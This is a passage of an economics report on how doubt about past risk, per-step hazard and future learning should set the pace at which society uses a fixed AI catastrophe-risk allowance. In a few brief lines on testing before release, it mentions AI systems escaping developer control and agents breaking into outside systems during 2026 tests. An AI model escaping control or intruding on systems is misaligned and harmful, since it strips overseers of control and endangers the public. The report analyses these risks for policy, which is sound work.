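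In *Comparative Risk Aversion*, Bommier, Chassagnon and Le Grand (2010) criticise this way of separating the attitudes. They show that in a popular version of the model, a planner with a higher risk-aversion parameter is not always more averse to making an existing gamble riskier. This may explain why other research using the model found that higher risk aversion sometimes reduces saving. They propose a stricter definition, under which a more risk-averse person must reject every increase in risk that a less risk-averse person rejects. Under this definition and weak conditions, risk aversion always increases saving against an uncertain income. *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings* extends the result to people who live forever.

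If the two periods are two generations, the wish for smooth spending becomes a view about fairness. In the logarithmic example, the first generation gets 0.158 points and the second gets a gamble worth as much to it as a certain 0.233 points, so prudence leaves the first generation with the worse prospects. *Utilitarianism, prioritarianism, and intergenerational equity* finds that in this kind of division, under standard assumptions, a planner who gives extra weight to whichever generation has the worse prospects gives the first one more than a planner who adds up utilities. But even a planner who made the two generations' prospects exactly equal would still be cautious, giving the first 0.1875 points, a quarter less than with a known remainder.

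### When the stock fluctuates

The wish for smooth spending matters even more when the stock rises and falls at random. Epaulard and Pommeret (2003), in *Optimally eating a stochastic cake*, solve a similar model in which both the resource stock and technical progress are uncertain. They separate risk aversion from smoothing and find that the results depend crucially on whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below one.

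A simpler version, derived here with standard methods and without technical progress, shows why. Suppose the stock changes at random by a percentage with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ a year, and the planner can always see how much is left. If δ is the discount rate, γ is risk aversion and ψ is the elasticity of substitution, the best fraction of the stock to spend each year is

ψδ + (ψ − 1) · γσ²/2.

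The first term is the rate for a stock that does not fluctuate. For the square root, where ψ is 2, it is 6 percent a year, as in the previous section. The quantity γσ²/2 is the yearly percentage of the stock that the planner would give up to eliminate the fluctuations, so in effect the unspent stock shrinks at that rate. This shrinkage lowers the return on saving, which is a reason to spend now, but it also leaves less for the future, which is a reason to save more. The first effect is larger if ψ is above one, the second is larger if ψ is below one, and they cancel if ψ is exactly one.

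With a discount rate of 3 percent, a standard deviation of 10 percent and risk aversion of 2, a planner with an elasticity of 2 spends 7 percent of the stock a year, compared with 6 percent if there were no uncertainty. With an elasticity of one half, uncertainty lowers the spending rate from 1.5 to 1 percent. Doubling risk aversion to 4 moves the two spending rates further apart, to 8 and 0.5 percent.

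The same planner can therefore spend faster because of one kind of uncertainty and slower because of another, depending on whether the uncertainty grows with the amount saved. An error in the record of past risk is a fixed number of percentage points, and society cannot shrink it by spending what remains. It resembles an uncertain income, which people save to guard against. This makes the two-period model the better guide for a planner who does not know how much risk society has already taken, and that planner should slow down whether the elasticity is above or below one.

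### A planner who may not survive

A society that might be destroyed by something other than AI, such as a nuclear war, has reason to enjoy the benefits of AI early. Menahem Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965) analyses the same problem for individuals who do not know how long they will live. In Yaari's model, a person multiplies the benefit of each future year by the chance of being alive to enjoy it, which has the same effect as adding the yearly death rate to the discount rate.

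The starting rates in the previous section were all proportional to the discount rate, so the amount of other danger that would cancel the planner's caution is too. With exponential beliefs about the remainder, doubt halves the starting rate, and the other danger needed to offset this equals the discount rate. With uniform beliefs it is half the discount rate, and with two possible remainders a third. At a discount rate of 3 percent, these thresholds are 3, 1.5 and 1 percent a year. At 0.1 percent, they are 0.1, 0.05 and about 0.03 percent. Uncertain survival therefore matters little to an impatient planner but can matter a lot to a patient one, who would otherwise spend extremely slowly.

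Whether risk aversion makes this planner spend faster or slower again depends on which attitude the term refers to. *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) applies Yaari's model to a 65-year-old with $100 in savings, with interest and discount rates both at 2.5 percent. With a curvature of 4, the best plan is to spend $4.61 a year at first, falling to $3.59 at age 90 and $2.18 at 100. With a curvature of 8, spending starts lower, at $4.12, as if the retiree expected to live longer.

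Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, points out that Yaari's model assumes people are neutral to risk over the length of life. In that model, the curvature of the utility function governs how evenly the retiree spreads spending over the years, including years that may never come. Someone who is averse to risk over a whole life wants above all to avoid a life that is both short and poor. They can't rule out an early death, but they can avoid having lived frugally before it by spending more while young, so this kind of risk aversion makes them less patient. Bommier and colleagues state a general principle that risk aversion makes people more willing to move resources from good outcomes to bad ones. Saving does this when the bad outcome is a small remainder, but when it is an early end, only early spending helps, because savings are then worthless.

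Both forces can act on the same planner. Suppose the benefit in each period is the square root of spending and the remainder is again 0.25 or 0.75 percent. One planner adds the benefits of the two periods. Another is more risk-averse about the total benefit and maximises the average of its logarithm.

| Chance that society does not reach the second period | First-period spending, benefits added up | First-period spending, more risk-averse about the total |
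|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.170 | 0.156 |
| 10% | 0.183 | 0.181 |
| 20% | 0.196 | 0.199 |

Extra risk aversion slows spending when survival is certain and speeds it up slightly when society has a 20 percent chance of ending before the second period. The two effects cancel when that chance is about 13 percent, or roughly 0.6 percent a year if the second period begins 25 years after the first. A society that keeps to a 1 percent allowance cannot create that much danger through AI development, so the danger would have to come from other causes. If AI could reduce it, society would have a further reason to start early. Yet every figure in the table is below 0.25 points, so doubt about the remainder still affects spending more than doubt about survival does.

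The danger from other causes may change over time. Huang and colleagues compare a retiree whose death rate follows a known path with one who observes their death rate as it changes unpredictably, when both have the same initial chance of reaching each age. With logarithmic utility, both initially spend the same amount. The second retiree spends more at first if the curvature is above one and less if it is below one. This difference arises because the second retiree can adjust to news, but it is small.

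Yaari's argument is easy to misuse. A government that expects to lose the next election, or a company that expects a rival to overtake it, also has a private reason to spend the allowance early. Society does not share that reason, because the people who would benefit from later AI development will still be there after the government or company has gone. When a developer argues for speed because its own future is uncertain, a regulator should ask who else depends on the remainder.

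### Can household spending reveal attitudes to catastrophe?

A planner needs numbers for curvature to use any of these formulas, and economists often estimate them from how households spend and save. The first difficulty is that such data may not reveal people's attitude to an early end at all. *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier 2007) compares Yaari's model with one in which people have no built-in impatience but are averse to risk over their whole lives. If everyone faces the same death rates, and people in Yaari's model do not prefer later benefits to earlier ones, the second model can reproduce the spending patterns of the first almost exactly. Someone who spends early might be impatient by nature or afraid of a short life, and their spending would look the same.

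The two models respond differently to a change in death rates. Bommier calibrates both so that a 30-year-old American in 1937 discounts the future by 4 percent a year, then lowers death rates to those of 1960. The discount rate falls by about a quarter of a percentage point in Yaari's model and by 1.74 points in one version of the other. For a planner deciding how a change in nuclear risk should affect the use of an AI allowance, the choice of model could matter more than the estimate of curvature.

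Comparing groups with different death rates could help settle which model is right. Bommier cites two American studies in which groups that tend to die younger, such as people with less education, discounted the future much more heavily than their death rates alone would explain. This fits the model with aversion to a short life. But poverty could also explain it, since people who struggle to pay this month's bills have good reason to prefer money now. In *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, Bommier and Villeneuve (2004) find that the standard model fits the available data on how people value risks to their lives better when aversion to risk over the length of life is added.

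Even a perfect estimate would describe how people feel about their own deaths, which leave their families and the rest of society alive. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would leave no such survivors, and we can't infer how much worse people consider that from anything households buy or save. Household curvature is a better guide to how quickly extra income loses its value, which matters for the benefits of AI insofar as they arrive as income.

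For most of the calculations here, the curvature of u should reflect only society's losses from having less AI development. Society has already expressed its attitude to catastrophe by choosing an allowance of 1 percent rather than 0.1 or 10 percent. Raising the curvature because catastrophe is terrible would count that attitude twice. If people fear catastrophe more than the allowance reflects, it would be clearer to lower the allowance or require more confidence that society stays within it.

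## What if the unknown is the hazard of each step?

Suppose now that the record of past risk is perfect and the remainder is exactly 0.5 percent, but nobody knows the hazard per unit of activity, and therefore how much of the remainder the next round of AI development will use. Doubt about the hazard can slow spending of the allowance, as doubt about the remainder usually does, but it can also speed spending up or make no difference.

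### Two deposits in one mine

In 1978, Hoel compared the two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a company that owns two deposits, A and B, in the same mine. B lies deeper, so the company has to empty A before it can start on B. It knows A's size and extraction cost, but learns B's only when A runs out.

The only real choice is that date, T, because for each date there is one best way to spread A over the years before it. The company maximises

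F(T) + e^(−δT) · E[g(R, b)],

where F(T) is the present value of A, δ is the discount rate, and g is the value of B when work on it starts, given its stock R and its unit cost b. At the best date,

F′(T) = δ · e^(−δT) · E[g(R, b)].

The left side is the gain from making A last slightly longer, and the right side is the loss from making B wait. If B is likely to be valuable, waiting loses more, so the company empties A faster. Doubt about B therefore matters only through its effect on B's expected value.

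An extra tonne is worth less in a large deposit than in a small one, so uncertainty about the size of B lowers its expected value. This leads to Hoel's first proposition, that a mean-preserving spread in the size of B slows the extraction of A. In the cake-eating example with a remainder of 0.25 or 0.75 percent, the planner takes about 18 years to use up the 0.25 percentage points that are certain. If the remainder were known to be 0.5 percent, the planner would use up the first 0.25 points in 11.6 years.

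Uncertainty about the cost of B has the opposite effect. The company chooses its extraction schedule after learning the cost, so it can extract early if B is cheap and postpone if B is expensive. Under a fixed schedule, the value of B would fall linearly with the cost, but the freedom to adjust makes an uncertain cost worth more on average than a certain one with the same mean. The second proposition is that a mean-preserving spread in the cost of B speeds up the extraction of A.

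In an example calculated for this report, A holds one unit that costs nothing to extract and B is unlimited, again with square-root benefits and a 3 percent discount rate. If the unit cost of B is known to be 2, the company empties A in 11.2 years. If the cost is equally likely to be 1 or 3, it empties A in 7.2 years.

By the third proposition, a change in uncertainty has no effect on the extraction of A if it leaves the company's maximum expected welfare the same. The earlier shortcut for the starting rate relies on this result. In the calculation, B is exactly as valuable when the cost could be 1 or 3 as when it is known to be 1.5, so a company that knew the cost was 1.5 would also empty A in 7.2 years.

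Economists sometimes use a fixed stock as a simplified model of a resource that never quite runs out but gradually becomes more expensive to extract. Hoel warns that the two can have different implications under uncertainty. A society that counts the risk of each AI project against that project, but sets no limit on total risk, should not assume that uncertainty will affect it in the same way as a society with an allowance.

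The company may also learn about B gradually while it works on A, as *The Effect of Uncertainty and Learning on Resource Depletion* (Alfsen, 1987) assumes. Its decision then depends on how much each further year on A raises the expected value of B. If the yearly gain is above the discount rate, the company may keep working on A after that work has stopped paying for itself. If the gain is below the discount rate, faster learning makes the company leave A sooner, because reaching B is now worth more. Alfsen remarks that this may be the opposite of what people would expect.

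### When both periods draw on one allowance

Hoel's cost result does not carry over directly to a risk allowance. The company cannot leave part of A in the ground and add it to B later, so it needs to know only B's total value. An allowance is a single stock, so every point spent now is unavailable later. The planner therefore has to estimate the value of the last point saved, and doubt can lower that value while raising the total value of the future.

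The following result for an allowance is derived here. The planner knows the remainder R and today's hazard per unit of activity, h₁, and spends q₁ points in the first period. The future hazard, h, then becomes known, and the R − q₁ points left over pay for (R − q₁)/h units of activity. The benefit of a units is a^(1−r)/(1−r), or the logarithm of a when r is 1, where r is relative risk aversion. One more point of saved allowance pays for 1/h units, so its value is

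(1/h) · [(R − q₁)/h]^(−r) = (R − q₁)^(−r) · h^(r−1).

The future hazard appears only in the last factor. Doubt that leaves the average hazard unchanged raises the average of h^(r−1) if the curve is convex and lowers it if the curve is concave:

- If r is below 1 or above 2, the curve is convex, so doubt makes saving more valuable and slows present spending.
- If r is between 1 and 2, the curve is concave, so doubt speeds present spending up.
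- If r is exactly 1 or 2, doubt has no effect, because h^(r−1) is then either constant or a straight line.

The planner gains from doubt about the hazard if r is below 2 and loses if it is above. Similarly, a consumer can gain from an unstable price by buying more when the price is low. Schmitz, Shalit and Turnovsky (1980), in *Consumer's Surplus, Price Instability, and Consumer Welfare*, show that whether consumers prefer an unstable price depends on their relative risk aversion, on how demand responds to price and income, and on the share of the budget they spend on the good. In the two-period model the planner spends everything that is left on activity, which fixes all of these factors except risk aversion.

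The planner's response to a better or worse future changes direction at r = 1. Below 1, the planner saves more when saving becomes more rewarding, and doubt makes it more rewarding. Between 1 and 2, doubt still improves the future, but the planner responds by saving less. Above 2, doubt makes the future worse, and the planner saves more to compensate.

The table shows how much first-period activity changes when there is doubt about the future hazard. The remainder is 0.5 percent, the present hazard is known to be 0.1 points per unit, and the future hazard has the same average. In the middle column the future hazard is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 points. In the right-hand column it is lognormal, with a 95th percentile ten times the median, as in the earlier example of a confidence limit.

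| Relative risk aversion | Future hazard 0.05 or 0.15 | Future hazard much less certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11% | −63% |
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.5 | +1% | +8% |
| 2 | none | none |
| 3 | −4% | −32% |
| 4 | −7% | −63% |

Doubt about the future hazard never speeds activity up by much. Even at the most favourable value of r, the increase is 1.2 percent in the middle column and about 8 percent in the right-hand one, while the cuts can be large. A planner who does not know r therefore risks a bigger mistake by ignoring this doubt than by responding to it. But moderate doubt about the future hazard matters much less than equal doubt about the remainder. With logarithmic benefits, where r is 1, an error of 50 percent either way in the remainder cut first-period spending by 37 percent, while the same proportional error in the future hazard has no effect.

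### Which average stays fixed?

Economists studied a similar problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Alfred Marshall thought insecurity discouraged saving, because someone stronger might take what a peasant had stored. Kenneth Boulding expected someone with an uncertain job to save more than someone with a safe one. Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, points out that they were discussing different risks. Boulding was describing uncertain future income, against which savings are a safe reserve, while Marshall was describing an uncertain return on savings, which means that whoever saves more also has more to lose.

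The remainder resembles Boulding's uncertain income, and the future hazard resembles Marshall's uncertain return. Like a fluctuating stock, an uncertain return gives one reason to spend now and another to save more. With power-function benefits and a fixed average return, Sandmo finds that the reason to spend is stronger when relative risk aversion, r, is below 1, and the reason to save is stronger when r is above 1. Baiardi, Magnani and Menegatti (2019), in *The theory of precautionary saving*, give a more general condition, which they credit to Rothschild and Stiglitz. For an uncertain return to guarantee extra saving, a measure called relative prudence must exceed 2; prudence alone is not enough. Relative prudence is r + 1 for a power function, so the two conditions agree.

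This rule has one threshold, whereas the rule for an unknown allowance has two, because the rules hold different averages fixed. The return on a saved point of allowance is the amount of activity it allows, 1/h, where h is the hazard per unit of activity. If the hazard is known to be 0.1 points per unit, one point allows 10 units. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, one point allows either 20 units or 6.7, an average of 13.3. Uncertainty therefore raises the average return by a third, even though the average hazard is still 0.1.

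When r is below 2 and not exactly 1, two advisers could both add doubt without changing the average and still give opposite advice, because one holds the average return fixed and the other holds the average hazard fixed. With r at 0.5, for example, the first would recommend faster spending and the second slower spending. Experts on AI usually estimate the chance of harm, not the amount of activity that a given chance of harm permits, so the average hazard is the more natural one to hold fixed.

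### When the price is likely to rise

The average hazard per step may change. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the last stretch of development before AI surpasses top human experts. In its illustrative scenario, the second half of the capability gains carries three times as much danger as the first half if development runs at full speed.

Suppose a planner in the two-period example knows that the hazard per unit of activity will triple. With r at 0.5, the planner spends 75 percent of the remainder in the first period, while each unit carries less risk. With r at 1 the share is 50 percent, and with r at 2 it is 37 percent, because the planner saves more for later, when each unit will use up more of the remainder. Unless r is close to 1, an expected rise of this size matters more than an error of 50 percent above or below the average.

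Comparing the hazard to a price works best for step hazard. With state hazard, an advance that takes twice as long uses twice as much of the allowance, so a planner who slows down because of doubt increases the amount each advance uses.

### The same unknown hazard in both periods

The planner may not know today's hazard either. In this example, also worked out here with logarithmic benefits, the remainder is again 0.5 percent. The hazard is either 0.05 or 0.15 percentage points per unit, with equal probability, and is the same in both periods. The planner learns which only after the first period.

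The remainder pays for 10 units of activity in total if the hazard is low and 3.33 if it is high. If a₁ is first-period activity, the best plan satisfies

1/a₁ = ½ · [1/(10 − a₁) + 1/(3.33 − a₁)],

which simplifies to a₁² − 10a₁ + 16.67 = 0. The solution is about 2.11 units. At a known hazard of 0.1 the planner would choose 2.5, so doubt cuts first-period activity by 15 percent. If the hazard turns out to be low, 7.89 units are left for the second period, and if it is high, 1.22.

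An unknown hazard that applies throughout is therefore equivalent to an unknown stock, measured in activity instead of risk. The larger possible stock is three times the smaller one, as in the earlier example with a remainder of 0.25 or 0.75 percent, and the planner again spends 37 percent less than if the average stock were certain. The planner spends only 15 percent less than if the hazard were known to be its average of 0.1, because that hazard would allow a stock of 5 units, which is smaller than the average stock of 6.67.

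Here risk aversion never reverses the effect of doubt. The cut is 9 percent when r is 0.5 and 22 percent when r is 2, and it approaches a third as r grows. A planner who is unsure about today's hazard should slow down at all these values of r, but the direction is unclear when only the future hazard is in doubt.

### Better accounts or better measurement?

A regulator with a limited budget may have to choose between reconstructing how much risk society has already taken and measuring the hazard of current activity. The table compares the two for a planner with logarithmic benefits, an average remainder of 0.5 percent and an average hazard of 0.1 points per unit. When the remainder is unknown, it is either 0.25 or 0.75 percent, and when the hazard is unknown, it is either 0.05 or 0.15 points. The last column shows the increase in the remainder that would benefit the planner as much as learning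 the truth before the first period instead of after it.

| What the planner does not know | First-period activity, units | Cut | Value of knowing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.50 | none | none |
| The hazard | 2.11 | 15% | 13% larger remainder |
| The remainder | 1.58 | 37% | 13% larger remainder |
| Both, for unrelated reasons | 1.27 | 49% | 29% larger remainder |
| Both, because past activity had the same unknown hazard | 1.10 | 56% | 42% larger remainder |

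The regulator should make a larger cut when it is unsure of the remainder than when it is unsure of the hazard of each step, but resolving either doubt is worth the same. The size of the cut is therefore a poor guide to where the regulator should spend money on information.

The last row supports measuring the hazard. Suppose society began with an allowance of 1 percent and has since carried out 5 units of activity. If the hazard is 0.05 percentage points per unit, society has taken a risk of 0.25 percent, and the remaining 0.75 percent allows 15 more units. If the hazard is 0.15 points, it has taken 0.75 percent, and the rest allows only 1.7 more. One good measurement of the hazard, combined with a record of past activity, would settle both questions. An account of past risk could do so too, but only if it was compared with the amount of activity that produced it.

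Incident data often don't show the hazard per unit of activity. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how often people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how much harm each use causes. Only the last is a hazard per unit of activity. In their case study of chatbots and self-harm, a search of a public database found two matching reports from 2024 and twelve from 2025. The estimated number of harmful cases rose from two to between about 10,000 and 110,000, because some of the later reports covered many cases.

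Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and exposure separately, and making no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of about 170, so by that standard a regulator has no usable figure for either past risk or present hazard. Trends may be easier to estimate, because a constant bias affects all the years being compared in the same way. But a regulator can't tell from a trend alone how much activity an allowance permits, because that depends on the level of the hazard.

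Legally required reports will help only a little. California's SB-53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover only a handful of frontier developers, and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires the reports to be made public. To estimate a hazard from them, a regulator would also need records of how much the developers had trained, tested and used their models.

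Measurements of the current hazard can also be added up into a running total for use in later years. Gan mentions a budget for cumulative hazard as a way to limit the probability of catastrophe directly, and such a budget would need this total. Gan also acknowledges that the model idealises the measurement of hazard. A proposed monthly ceiling on risk would depend on outside assessors being able to measure hazard.

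Early forecasts of a hazard that applies only to future systems are less useful. With logarithmic benefits, such a forecast has no value in the first period because it would not change how much of the allowance the planner uses. The planner does need to know the hazard once those systems arrive. Otherwise, a planner who must stay within the allowance in every case has to assume 0.15 points per unit, and will carry out only a third of the permitted activity if the true hazard is 0.05.

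A regulator should prioritize accounts of past risk where developers' past activity differed from what they do now. Tests of current models reveal little about the risk from a retired model or from a period when a safeguard was switched off. A regulator can estimate those risks only from logs and incident records, which it has to secure before developers delete them.

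## Should spending wait until the hazard is better known?

Measuring the hazard takes time, and society must decide how much AI development to allow in the meantime. The calculations so far compared a planner who is unsure of the hazard with one who is not. This section compares two planners who are equally unsure, only one of whom expects to learn the hazard before the next decision. Expecting to learn it can be a reason to spend either more slowly or faster now.

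### What the prospect of an answer changes

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studies this comparison in general. A person makes a first decision, receives a signal about the future, makes a second decision, and then learns the truth. Epstein keeps the initial uncertainty the same and varies only how much the signal reveals. A more revealing signal leads to more extreme beliefs, leaving the person fairly sure of either good or bad news. The person should save more at first if a saved unit is worth more, on average, under extreme beliefs than under moderate ones, and less if it is worth less.

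In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can turn farmland into highways but cannot turn highways back into farmland. The more the planner will later learn about the value of each, the less land they should pave now. The answer is less intuitive in another example, where someone divides their wealth between spending and saving and will learn about the return on savings before deciding again. Spending is also irreversible, but better information raises early saving only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Above 1 it lowers early saving, and at exactly 1 it has no effect. Information makes it more useful to have something left, but it also improves the future, so the person has less need to provide for it.

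*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies this reasoning to a product that may turn out to be toxic, with damage proportional to the total amount consumed. In the cases where a clear rule exists, the prospect that scientists will soon know more is a reason for society to cut back early only if prudence is more than twice as large as risk aversion.

Risk aversion matters in this rule because society can match its later consumption to the danger. This makes society better off on average, so it needs to save less now, and the reduction is larger when the benefit curve bends more sharply. Prudence strengthens the reason to save more. Society will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news, which makes its future consumption more variable as seen from today, and a prudent planner saves against that. If benefits follow a power function of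 consumption x with relative risk aversion r, risk aversion is r/x and prudence is (r + 1)/x. Prudence is then more than twice risk aversion when r + 1 > 2r, or r < 1.

Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of r from 0.1 to 100, and a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the returns on shares. For any value above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more now, unless irreversibility outweighs it. Irreversibility matters when bad news would make society want to undo its past consumption. In their numerical example with square-root benefits, the prospect of evidence that would shift the odds from 50–50 to 70–30 cuts early consumption from 10 units to 4, or to less than 2 if society cannot undo its consumption. When r is 2, the two effects conflict, so better information can raise or lower early consumption.

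Later work is divided on how far irreversibility supports caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption over time. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich judge that the recommendation to take precautions has a "weak economic basis" because other effects interfere.

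The dividing line at r = 1 also appears with a risk allowance. In a calculation made for this report, the remainder is 0.5 percent, today's hazard is 0.1 percentage points per unit of activity, and the future hazard is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 points. A planner who will never learn which it is must assume 0.15 to be sure of staying within the allowance. With r at 0.5, this planner spends 0.30 points in the first of two periods, while one who expects to learn the future hazard in time spends 0.22. With r at 1, both spend 0.25. With r at 2, the planner who expects to learn spends more, at 0.25 points compared with 0.22 for the other.

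### Slowing down or stopping

If the unknown hazard also applies today, the planner must choose how much to do before learning what the hazard is. Suppose the hazard is constant, and research will reveal in ten years whether it is 0.05 or 0.15 percentage points per unit of activity. The remainder of 0.5 percent is enough for a total of either 10 or 3.33 units. The table compares four plans, also calculated for this report, assuming square-root benefits and a discount rate of 3 percent. The last column gives the known stock of activity that the planner would value as much as each plan. Every plan is certain to keep society within the allowance.

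| Plan | Activity in the first ten years, units | Worth as much as a known stock of |
|---|---|---|
| Never learn the hazard, and assume the worst | 1.50 | 3.33 units |
| Halt for ten years, then learn it | 0 | 3.41 units |
| Continue slowly, and learn it after ten years | 2.09 | 5.88 units |
| Know it from the start | 3.01 on average | 6.22 units |

A complete halt is barely better than never learning the hazard, because ten years of lost benefits offset almost all of the gain from learning it. Continuing slowly gets most of the value of knowing the hazard from the start. The planner can do this because 2.09 units would use at most 0.31 points of the allowance, even at the higher hazard.

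A planner who expects to learn the hazard would do more in the first ten years than one who assumes the worst forever, but less than one who budgets with the average hazard of 0.1. The planner who assumes the worst would do only 1.50 units in that time. The one who uses the average would do 2.26, and would break the allowance if the hazard was high and nobody discovered it.

Two assumptions behind the table favour activity. The first is square-root benefits, which make the first units of activity extremely valuable, so stopping altogether gives up a great deal. The second is the discount rate. If it were 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year halt would be only as bad for the planner as losing about 2 percent of the stock, and a patient society might accept that for the sake of a simpler rule. However, the calculation also assumes that waiting is safe, which would be false if models already in use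 created a state hazard.

### When knowledge comes with time

In that example, the answer came on a fixed date whatever society did. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a similar assumption about AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it is harmful, the bad news comes at a random date that does not depend on how many sectors have switched. Some sectors that have switched cannot go back.

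Each year without bad news makes it less likely that any is coming. Society should therefore start with the sectors where harm would be smallest and add others as its confidence grows. Adoption is gradual and typically accelerates. The planner in the model is risk-neutral, so this caution comes entirely from irreversibility.

A faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. One reason is that harm grows with the technology's capabilities, so sectors that cannot switch back suffer more. The other is that when benefits grow quickly, most of their value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

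The 2023 working paper version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* gives an example in which a new technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, society learns this after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Solving the model's equations for the first sector shows that adoption should nevertheless begin sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of about 18.

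The assumption that people will learn of a technology's dangers whether or not they use it is hard to apply to the gravest AI risks. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere. That is plausible for disinformation or harm to schooling, but if a catastrophe can come only from building and running more capable models, a society that does not build them learns nothing from the absence of a disaster. Years without one would then justify faster adoption only if researchers had been looking for the danger in some other way.

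### When knowledge comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover a harm only by using AI. The more they use it in the first of two periods, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second. Early use then has a benefit that a cautious planner would otherwise miss.

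The table applies the model to a case in which full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. The entries show how much of the possible adoption should happen in the first period. (They are calculated here from the model's payoff equations, because two of the formulas printed in the January 2024 draft do not follow from those equations.)

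| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | Use reveals harm, and society can reverse adoption | Use reveals harm, but adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If society can reverse adoption, the chance to learn raises the highest probability of harm at which full use is worthwhile from 25 to 39 percent. If adoption is permanent, the chance to learn leads an optimistic planner to slow down, to keep some sectors free of a harm that may still appear, and a moderately pessimistic planner to start a trial they would otherwise refuse. Gans also considers laboratory learning, which requires no public use. It gives no reason to speed up adoption, and it slows an optimistic planner if adoption is permanent.

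This argument for early use weakens as the possible damage grows. If the damage were 1,000 times the benefit of a period's use, the planner should start only if the chance of harm was below 0.19 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if nobody could learn. Being able to learn nearly doubles the risk worth taking, but that risk is still very small. Even this overstates the case for early use, because in the model one period of full use is certain to expose any harm. A year of AI development with a hazard of a fraction of a percent would very probably pass without a catastrophe, even if the hazard was at the high end of the planner's estimates.

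### Testing before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who believes that the risks are real and that the only way to deal with them is to "ship product and learn". Their model supports a more limited version of this approach. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise, it allows a test on a limited number of users and uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or order its withdrawal.

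In this model, unlike the others, developers are more optimistic than the regulator and keep their beliefs private. Making developers pay for the harm they cause then fails, because an optimist expects to pay little. Limiting the number of users works whatever the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of such a limited release.

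In this model, it is always worth testing a system on at least a few people, however dangerous it looks, as long as the results might justify a release. This follows because testing on the first few users reveals the most, and harm is assumed to be proportional to the number of users. The assumption about harm fits fraud or addictive products, but an AI system that escaped its developers' control could do the same damage whether ten people had been using it or ten million. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, before reaching ordinary users. For such dangers, the test itself uses some of the allowance, and limiting the number of users does little to reduce the amount used.

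The rule also depends on being able to withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator can only permit or forbid it. That seems too strong, because even if a release to one hospital is permanent, its results can still inform the decision about every other hospital, as in the last column of the table for Gans's model. The choice is closer to all or nothing when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), since anyone can then copy and run it.

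### A cap that moves with the evidence

In practice people learn about AI both by using it and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both in *Technology Speed Limits*. At each date a developer chooses how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back down. Both scaling and the passage of time may reveal whether the technology is dangerous, and some side effects may appear only after enough of both. The developer may know more than the regulator, and is more willing to gamble because it bears less of the harm or gets more of the gains.

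The regulator's best rule is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows by then, and makes that level the developer's maximum. The developer may go more slowly without penalty.

This speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. If the developer knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can do no better than follow its own preferred path, so no rule can guarantee more than the value of that path. The speed limit guarantees at least that much, because a developer keener to gamble than society will go below the limit only for reasons society shares, such as private bad news or a wish to wait for more information.

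Other rules give the same guarantee, but a later regulator would want to abandon them. At some point they would require the regulator to pay the developer to scale further than it otherwise would, and the regulator would then do better to cancel the payment and let a worried developer stop early. The adaptive speed limit is the only rule that 
gives the guarantee without ever giving a regulator this kind of reason to change it. Unlike a risk allowance, it therefore does not depend on governments binding their successors, which is a real advantage. The proof that it is the only such rule assumes a finite number of possible technology levels.

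The guarantee covers what the developer might know or want, but not how dangerous the technology is. The regulator and the developer start from the same beliefs about that danger, and if those beliefs are too optimistic, the limit will be too high. The theorems therefore support a particular form of regulation but don't establish how high the limit should be. A regulator with an allowance would still need an estimate of the hazard to convert a speed limit into points of risk.

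Koh and Sanguanmoo also model the case where waiting reduces the danger itself, for example by giving safety research or new laws time to take effect. Waiting then helps even if nobody learns anything new about the hazard. The same form of rule remains best in this case, under their assumption that mitigation gets no easier as the technology is scaled up.

### When the lesson is the catastrophe

Learning from use helps only if someone can act on what they learn. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, it comes too late to be useful. Surviving another year is almost no help either, because it is such weak evidence that the hazard is low.

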